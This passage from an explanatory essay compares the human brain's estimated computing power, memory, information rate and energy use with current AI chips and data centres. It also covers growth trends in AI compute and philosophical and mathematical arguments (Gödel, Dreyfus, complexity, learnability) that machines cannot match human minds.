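The last method starts from communication, since processors are of little use if data cannot reach them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which is what a standard supercomputer test counts. The group estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second for the brain, and found that eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each step they could take. Multiplying gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17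 FLOP/s. This is not independent evidence, because it reuses the mechanistic method's count of spikes and converts it to FLOP/s with a ratio that depends on how engineers balance supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single graphics chip and got a much lower figure of 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

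### "Enough to match" and "equivalent to"

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, with less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal probabilities. He is not a neuroscientist, the experts he spoke to disagreed with one another, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk leaned towards lower figures.

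An amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge when you have seen only one other bridge. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Brains clearly use more than the minimum for arithmetic, since a pocket calculator can do it with far less computing power.

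The FLOP/s "equivalent" of a brain is harder to define, because it depends on what the computer has to do. It could mean the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, to perform them the way a brain does, or to run a system that engineers could realistically discover. It could also mean the speed rating a brain would get if it were a computer. These numbers could be very different. People who use a "brain-equivalent" as a unit of computing are adopting a convention based on one of these estimates.

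Enough computing power to run a mind may also not be enough to create one. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Carlsmith therefore warned that even if his best guesses were right, they did not imply that human-level AI would arrive soon.

### Why estimates differ so widely

Carlsmith also collected earlier estimates, including those of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, Kurzweil, Bostrom (alone and with Sandberg), and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10^30.

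| Estimate | What it is based on | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 synapses, each active 10 times a second | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals a second, 5 bits per signal | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Scaling up from models of hearing and of the cerebellum | 10^14 to 10^15 |
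| Kurzweil, 2005 | Copying an individual personality (upper bound) | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, from groups of neurons down to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Computation inside neurons' branches as well as at synapses | 10^21 |
| AI Impacts | Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes, firing decisions and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |

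Some of the spread comes from the inputs. Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil (in 1999) all multiplied a number of synapses by a rate, and the rates were too high if Lennie's energy calculation is right. He calculated that an average of 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole body does, and Bostrom assumed 100. With a rate of 1, Bostrom's estimate falls to 2.5 × 10^15. The broad agreement among these three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a method and would all be wrong if the method were wrong.

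Most of the remaining spread comes from differences in the level of detail. Dettmers reached 10^21 by crediting neurons' branches, the dendrites, with a great deal of computation. Kurzweil's upper bound allows 1,000 calculations for every synaptic event, also to account for the dendrites. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the computation needed at many levels without choosing one, and their figure of 10^43 is for tracking the random behaviour of individual molecules. An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation suggested that the necessary level lay between networks of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and a model that includes the cell's chemistry, at 10^25, although people who attend such workshops are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

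The estimates also have different purposes. A system that only has to do what people can do may use any method that works, whereas an emulation has to reproduce a brain's inner workings. The emulation should therefore need more computation, and the estimates are mostly consistent with this. The units differ too, since a "synapse operation" or a "calculation" is not necessarily one FLOP.

### What an emulation would need today

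Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

The group estimated the hardware needed for a simple model of the brain and for a moderately detailed one, in which each neuron has five compartments. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the project's website, gives the requirement at human scale as about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Neither model includes long-term changes in the synapses, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. The group also calls the requirements "radically uncertain", because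 nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

Their figure is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and much of the difference may come from how the programs run. Most brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. By Carlsmith's count, a real synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, so nearly all of the updates are for synapses where no spike has just arrived. Programs that compute only when a spike arrives could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, but common software mostly lacks the features for this.

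Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottleneck in simulating mammal-sized brains is now memory and the interconnects that carry data between chips, rather than processing speed. A simulated synapse needs little arithmetic, but the machine has to hold its state in memory, fetch it, and send the result to neurons that may be on another chip. They note that computing speed has been growing about threefold every two years, while memory and interconnect speeds have grown only about 1.5-fold.

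Earlier simulations were also short of memory. In the 2000s, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program recomputed the wiring at every time step. A more recent team, led by Lu, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips with 16 gigabytes each, which is less than five bytes of memory per synapse. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Lu's team inferred the wiring from brain scans because nobody has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse. The work therefore shows that computers can run a network of this size, but not that the network can think.

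### How much a brain can store

Most neuroscientists believe that the brain stores memories largely in the strengths of its synapses, so the usual estimate of its storage multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. Measurements of synapses in 2015 suggested at least 4.7 bits each, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assume 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each and get 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 50 terabytes. With 10^15 synapses, the estimate would be ten times as large. Other researchers have argued for about one bit per synapse, or even a quarter of a bit, which would make the estimate much smaller.

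This counts only synapse strengths. A copy of a brain would also have to record which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online essay, allows about 100 bits per synapse for wiring, strength, type and position, which comes to about 2 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. The raw images from a scan detailed enough to trace the wiring would take up about 10^21 bytes, which the essay estimates is several hundred thousand times as much as the finished map.

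Synapses may not be the only place where the brain stores lasting memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, lists several findings that are hard to explain if they are. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the tiny spines on which synapses sit are replaced every two weeks, though memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, after metamorphosis has taken apart the relevant synapses. Cook suggests that neurons might also store memories through the machinery that reads their genes. He presents this as speculation, but if anything like it is true, counting synapses does not give an upper limit on how much a brain can store.

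### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, were mainly interested in how fast information passes through a person. They measured this rate by the number of different actions a person could take in a given time. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits is a choice among about 1,000.

Their main example is a fast typist, who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information on average, a result that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. So the rate is

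2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on that predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Small differences in how hard or how long they press a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second.

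Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder memorized one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Some activities are faster. Speech carries about 39 bits per second and reading 28 to 45, so the figure of 10 is best read as an order of magnitude.

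The senses take in far more. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and conclude that the brain discards all but one part in 10^8. The gap is smaller when measured at the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres and carries no more than 10^8 bits per second even when all of them are firing hard. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 10^7, scaled up from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, which still leaves a gap of at least a millionfold.

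Zheng and Meister use the same rate to estimate how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's speed, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. The human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes of inherited information. By this estimate, the brain's synapses could hold about 10,000 times as much as a person ever needs to store, so the brain might be able to store it very inefficiently.

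A low output rate does not imply that the brain computes little. A mathematician might work for a month to find out whether a statement is true, and the answer would be one bit. Zheng and Meister ask why people can pursue only one train of thought at a time when the senses handle thousands of signals at once. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the discrepancy "wouldn't be as big as it is".

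The main published objection comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue, in a comment that Xie and Alanwar describe, that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to unconscious control of the body. They believe this control occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes constant small corrections that never reach awareness. Sauerbrei accepts the figure for conscious tasks and called those findings "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information flow* (2025).

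Zheng and Meister anticipated a related objection, that the brain might unconsciously absorb far more than people can report. They cite an experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to them, but the change from seeing lines at every angle to seeing only near-vertical ones amounts to about two bits. This is a good answer for simple statistics of that kind, but it is less convincing for skills such as playing the violin, which people learn through years of small bodily corrections. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right about movement, the lifetime total of 4 gigabytes could be much too low.

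Thought may also run faster than behaviour, with the body holding it back. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, saying that people have a "bandwidth problem" and cannot communicate fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let him communicate at about 10 bits per second, no better than a telephone would. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open whether a faster inner stream exists, because all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. But Jiang expects diminishing returns from better implants, because a person still has to form each intention and confirm it before it counts as something they meant to say. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Neuralink's first users have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, slightly slower than a good typist.

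## How do today's machines compare with a brain in speed, memory, energy and number?

A leading AI chip of 2026 performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second. That is more than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives as his central estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. At his cautious upper figure of 10^21 FLOP/s, matching one brain would take 200,000 of these chips.

### Chips, data centres and the world's computing

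Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, each of which can take only 256 values. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit numbers because the major AI companies now often train and run their models with them.

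Newer chips are faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips provide as much computing as 278,000 H100s and draw 210 megawatts. Each GB200 therefore performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second and draws about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. Google's TPUv7 is nearly as fast. Nvidia has started to ship Rubin, the GB200's successor.

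Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The next largest, in Abilene, Texas, is owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI, and has about a million. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, puts worldwide sales at 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were probably running by then, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the total could reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

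The table divides each machine's peak speed by four estimates of what a brain needs.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Brains at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 chip | 5 × 10^15 | 500 | 5 | 1/20 | 1/200,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 290 million | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 3 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 | 40 |

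The world's AI chips could do the work of half of humanity's brains if the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power is right, but only the work of a small company's staff if the highest is right.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the brain estimates. Those in the table span a factor of 100 million, while Epoch's ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of two, so better data on hardware would hardly narrow the overall range. The 8-bit format is probably not a serious problem either. If a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths, as measurements from 2015 suggest, the format's 256 values are more than enough.

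Memory is a bigger problem. Carlsmith assumed that the computer would have enough of it. But a GB200 chip has a little under 200 gigabytes of fast memory, while Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses hold about 50 terabytes. By those figures, one chip can do the arithmetic of five brains but has less than one two-hundredth of one brain's storage. Chips also rarely reach their peak speeds, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

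### Signals and words

Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and signals travel much faster in machines than in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry a spike at about 100 metres per second, or ten centimetres in a millisecond. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, and light in a fibre covers that distance in a twentieth of a millisecond. A message can therefore cross a large data centre in less time than a spike takes to cross a brain, as long as the network's switches don't add too much delay.

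Faster parts don't make the whole machine faster by the same ratio, so reading speed is a more direct comparison. An adult reads about 240 words a minute and needs more than six hours for a 90,000-word novel. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues point out, because the hardware processes many input words at once.

Models write more slowly than they read, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second, a common rate, a chatbot writes about 2,200 words a minute. A fast typist copies text at 120 words a minute and composes more slowly. But many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a user may still wait several minutes for a short reply.

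### Memory and parameters

Working memory is what a mind can hold and use at once. Psychologists usually put the limit for adults at about four unrelated items. Leading language models accept inputs of about a million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels. These figures overstate the difference, because models often miss details in very long inputs, and one item in a person's memory can stand for a great deal. A chess master, for example, may remember a whole arrangement of pieces as one familiar pattern.

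People have a clearer advantage in continuing to learn. A person turns some of each day's experience into lasting memory, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Software can save notes from a conversation and feed them back to the model later, but this doesn't change the parameters. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the abilities that researchers are still trying to add.

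A model's parameters are often compared with a brain's synapses, though the two counts are not directly comparable. Some models have about a trillion (10^12) parameters, and a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 100 to 1,000 times as many. But a chip can use the same parameter for every word and every user, whereas a synapse works only at its own junction. A synapse's effect also depends on the timing of spikes, and its strength changes as the person learns. People use many of their synapses to see, move and regulate the body, none of which a language model has to do.

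Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, despite having fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. No person could do the same, even with more synapses, because they wouldn't have time to read that much.

### Energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a GB200 chip uses 95 times as much. Which is more efficient depends on the estimate of the brain's computing. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the chip uses about 380 watts for each brain-equivalent, which makes it 19 times less efficient than the brain. At 10^13, it uses less than 4 watts and is five times more efficient. The two are equally efficient at about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Most of the estimates in the previous section are higher than that, which would make the brain more efficient.

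Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, enough for 62 million brains. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. All the human brains in the world use about 160 gigawatts, about eight times as much as those data centres could draw.

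These figures are for capacity, and average use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of it. The figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Training and a lifetime of learning

A model's training can be compared with the computing a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company now called SpaceXAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a 30-year-old with a brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, the sum is

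30 years ≈ 9.5 × 10^8 seconds

9.5 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP

5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^23) ≈ 530 lifetimes

At 10^13 FLOP/s, the training run equals about 53,000 such lifetimes, at 10^17 about five, and at 10^21 less than a thousandth of one. Epoch also finds that training compute grows about fivefold each year, so later, undisclosed runs could well be larger.

Machines can also learn from far more text than a person hears. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of filtered text that reach three trillion tokens, or about 2.25 trillion words. A person who heard speech at 150 words a minute for six hours every day would hear about 590 million words in 30 years, so the collection is about 3,800 times as large. The real ratio is probably higher, because six hours a day is a generous assumption and the leading developers probably train on more than three trillion tokens.

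People also learn from their senses. If the optic nerve carries 10^7 bits per second, as the estimate from guinea-pig retinas suggests, one eye delivers about 800 terabytes in 30 years of waking life, compared with about 12 terabytes for the model's three trillion tokens. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else, so most of that visual data can't be necessary for language.

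Evolution may also explain some of the difference. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model's training usually starts with random parameters. But the human genome is less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge and probably helps mainly by making the brain good at learning.

The comparison also slightly understates what the models learn from their text, which is more than any one person knows. A single model can answer questions about law, medicine and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. Still, people learn any one of these subjects from far fewer examples. This matters for forecasts because developers may run out of new high-quality text later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. The human brain shows that a system can learn language from much less text.

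### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Some of the most important differences between machines and brains arise because an AI system is software. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence. Two of them, faster input and output and larger working memory, are described above. The other four have no close equivalent in people.

An operator can make an exact copy of a system's code and memory, including everything it has learned. The operator can also save a backup, or stop a copy when demand falls and restart it later with nothing lost.

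**Pooled experience.** Identical copies of a system can work on different tasks, and a training program can average the parameter changes computed from each copy's experience. Every copy then benefits from the others' experience. People have to put their experience into words, and others have to spend time reading or listening. But a record of what one system did doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it can be a poor guide for another system that has to make its own decisions.

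**Adjustable speed.** With more computing power, an operator can make a system work through its steps faster or explore several lines of thought in parallel, although the returns diminish. Nobody can do either to a brain. An operator can also pause a system for any length of time, which would be useful on a long space flight.

An AI system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running, so it doesn't have to stop working when its hardware wears out.

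All of these advantages grow with more computing power. A faster computer also helps a person get more done, but it helps a system that runs on it more. Copying and large memory already matter commercially, but systems mostly can't yet pool their experience continuously, because today's models don't keep learning after training.

The paper also gives some disadvantages of digital computing. It may always be less energy-efficient than analogue computing, in which physical quantities such as voltages vary continuously, as they do in neurons. A digital system must also convert signals whenever it senses or acts on the physical world.

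Machines' fast communication may also be a disadvantage. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has been good for human thought. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second and a person expresses only 10 bits per second, the brain does 10^14 operations for every bit expressed. To be understood, people have to compress what they know into general ideas and build detailed models of other people. A machine that can send all its raw data has less need for such abstractions and might never learn to form them.

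Models learn many human abstractions from human writing, which weakens Lawrence's argument. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough, because a system that learned its concepts from people might be poor at inventing new ones.

### Ten times more each year

The comparison between brains and machines is also changing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, from three trends:

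- Hardware: the computing that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.
- Investment: spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade.
- Algorithms: the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. The usual example is AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, whose accuracy developers can now match with far less training.

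Together, these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. If the trends lasted until 2030, effective compute would be about 1,000 times today's. If they lasted ten years, it would be 10^10 times today's, so developers could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run now, which is more copies than there are people.

Growth this fast would make the choice of brain estimate less important. The highest estimate in the table is 10^8 times the lowest, and tenfold annual growth covers that difference in eight years. If gains in algorithms count in full, estimates of 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain would give dates only two years apart for when machines reach a given number of brain-equivalents. The gap would be about three and a half years with physical computing alone, which grows 3.75-fold a year by the same figures.

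Recent measurements of growth in physical computing are somewhat lower. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest annual figure is 2.6. Because small differences compound, yearly growth of 2.6-fold in computing and threefold in algorithms would give a factor of about 800 million over ten years, instead of 10 billion. The paper also cites an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would give a factor of 3 × 10^13 with its original figures for hardware and investment.

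Growth in investment is the trend least likely to continue. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching a trillion dollars a year. If it grew 2.5-fold annually, it would reach 98 trillion dollars in five years, not far below the world's current economic output. So the growth has to slow within about five years unless AI makes the world economy much larger. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That may be right for the next year or two, but the limit on growth still applies over a decade.

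The leading AI companies' computing power has also grown faster than that of the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's grew 17-fold in two years, to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once a few companies use most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total production.

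Electricity sets a similar limit. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After ten more years at that rate, the largest data centre would need about 5,000 gigawatts, more than all the world's power stations now generate on average.

Progress in algorithms could also slow if researchers have already made the easiest improvements, though AI systems that help with research might offset this. Governments could restrict AI development after a serious accident. Developers might also use much of the extra computing for larger models, so the number of copies would grow more slowly than effective compute. But growth would continue even if spending stayed at today's level, because better chips and algorithms would still make a fixed AI workload cheaper every year.

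## Is there a limit that would keep machines near the human level?

Growth in computing would matter much less if something other than capacity kept machines at or below the human level. Some philosophers and computer scientists believe such a limit exists, and have argued for it from mathematical logic, the complexity of living brains and the difficulty of learning. Most of their arguments aim to show that a machine cannot fully match a mind, but a machine that fell short of that could still surpass people at most things.

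### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He showed how to construct, for each system, a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in the system". If the system proved this statement, it would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

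Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. A computer follows fixed rules, so whatever it can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. That system has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. Adding the statement to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel statement.

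The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the statement is true. The statement is true only if the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. If people were machines, they would be unable to prove their own Gödel statements, and nobody has shown that people can. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs try to remove it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a good reason to think that people are not wildly inconsistent, but the argument requires perfect consistency.

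The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several other objections. Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that writing down a system's Gödel statement requires understanding the system in detail, and a system that captured a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Whiteley argued in 1962 that people have the same kind of blind spot. Everyone except Lucas can assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" without contradiction, but this hardly makes Lucas less intelligent than everyone else.

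Roger Penrose's later version concludes that mathematicians do not use any procedure that they could know to be sound. That may be true, but they could be using a sound procedure without knowing it is sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find neither man's argument fully convincing, though they disagree about where the flaw lies.

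Even if Lucas were right, machines could still be far more capable than people. He wrote that the question was not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He accepted that machines would surpass people in many ways and that the one question they could not answer was rather trivial.

AI systems have since done research mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The first is written for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. Lean is the kind of formal system Lucas had in mind, and its Gödel statement did not prevent this proof. These results show that machines can do a great deal of mathematics within the limit Lucas described. They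 don't refute him, since he never predicted that machines would be bad at mathematics.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method to prove a narrower result, that no AI system that judges whether computer programs always finish can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if its answers are never wrong, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case for which a person has a provable answer.

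Their proof uses a special program that takes as input another program and a record of the AI system examining it. If the record ends with the verdict "always finishes", the special program runs the other program and then gives a different output. Otherwise it stops at once. Anyone who assumes that the AI system is accurate can prove that the special program always finishes, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly approved. But an accurate system can never approve the special program itself. If it did, someone could give the special program a copy of itself and the record of its approval, and its output would then have to differ from its own output, which is impossible.

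This limit is real but easy to avoid. It doesn't apply to a system that is occasionally wrong, or to one whose users don't assume it is infallible. A second AI system that trusted the first could also give the right answer, because the special program causes a problem only for the first. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and outside observers, who may be people or other machines.

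### Bodies and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that human skill depends on having a body and growing up among people. A carpenter doesn't consult rules about hammering and couldn't write down everything they know about it. Dreyfus was mainly attacking the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote out facts and rules by hand. That approach failed to produce common sense, which largely supports him. His argument is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, but he still doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples as people do.

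Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the much broader claim that an AI that equals human intelligence is "for mathematical reasons impossible". Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their colleague Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, summarizes their argument. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that nobody can do this because the brain is a complex system and nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts a complex system.

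Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for systems whose next step depends on more than the last one or two, and whose behaviour can't be averaged over time or space without losing information. They believe that language is like this, and that developers therefore have no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data.

Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex, but he doubts that anyone needs to emulate it, because most AI researchers would be satisfied with a system that gets similar results in another way. He also questions Landgrebe and Smith's demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

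The claim of impossibility also goes further than the evidence for it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no known type of mathematical model will work, which leaves open whether someone could invent another. Smith thinks this would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and he doesn't expect one, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). Rapaport is right that this prediction about mathematicians isn't a proof. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic".

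Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. Language models now write fluently, and engineers have used AI to translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. One can still deny that the models have mastered language, and Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to ChatGPT in the second edition of their book. But developers built these systems without emulating a brain, which is strong evidence that emulation is unnecessary for work done in text and code. It is much weaker evidence about nursing or plumbing, where Dreyfus's argument about the body is stronger.

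### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that a machine could think like a person in principle. They claim to prove that nobody could produce such a machine by training it on data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

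They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in every kind of situation and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

probability of a human-like response ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. For example, if people might show any of 10 behaviours out of a possible 1,000, a program that chose at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's would have to do a little better. Her method doesn't have to work every time.

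The proof links Ingenia's task to a known hard problem. The problem is to determine whether a short program predicts some data perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than guessing, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that an efficient method for Ingenia's task would also solve Hirahara's problem, so no such method can exist.

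Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The proof assumes a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, but Ingenia's method has to work only on data about people. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The proof would then rule out learning those labels, which networks did in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

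This seems decisive against the proof as published. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be too hard to learn. Some of it certainly is. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person could predict the next message, however many past ones they had seen.

Brains also face intractable problems. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* notes that choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases. People may manage by relying on regularities in the world or settling for answers that are good enough, and a machine could do the same.

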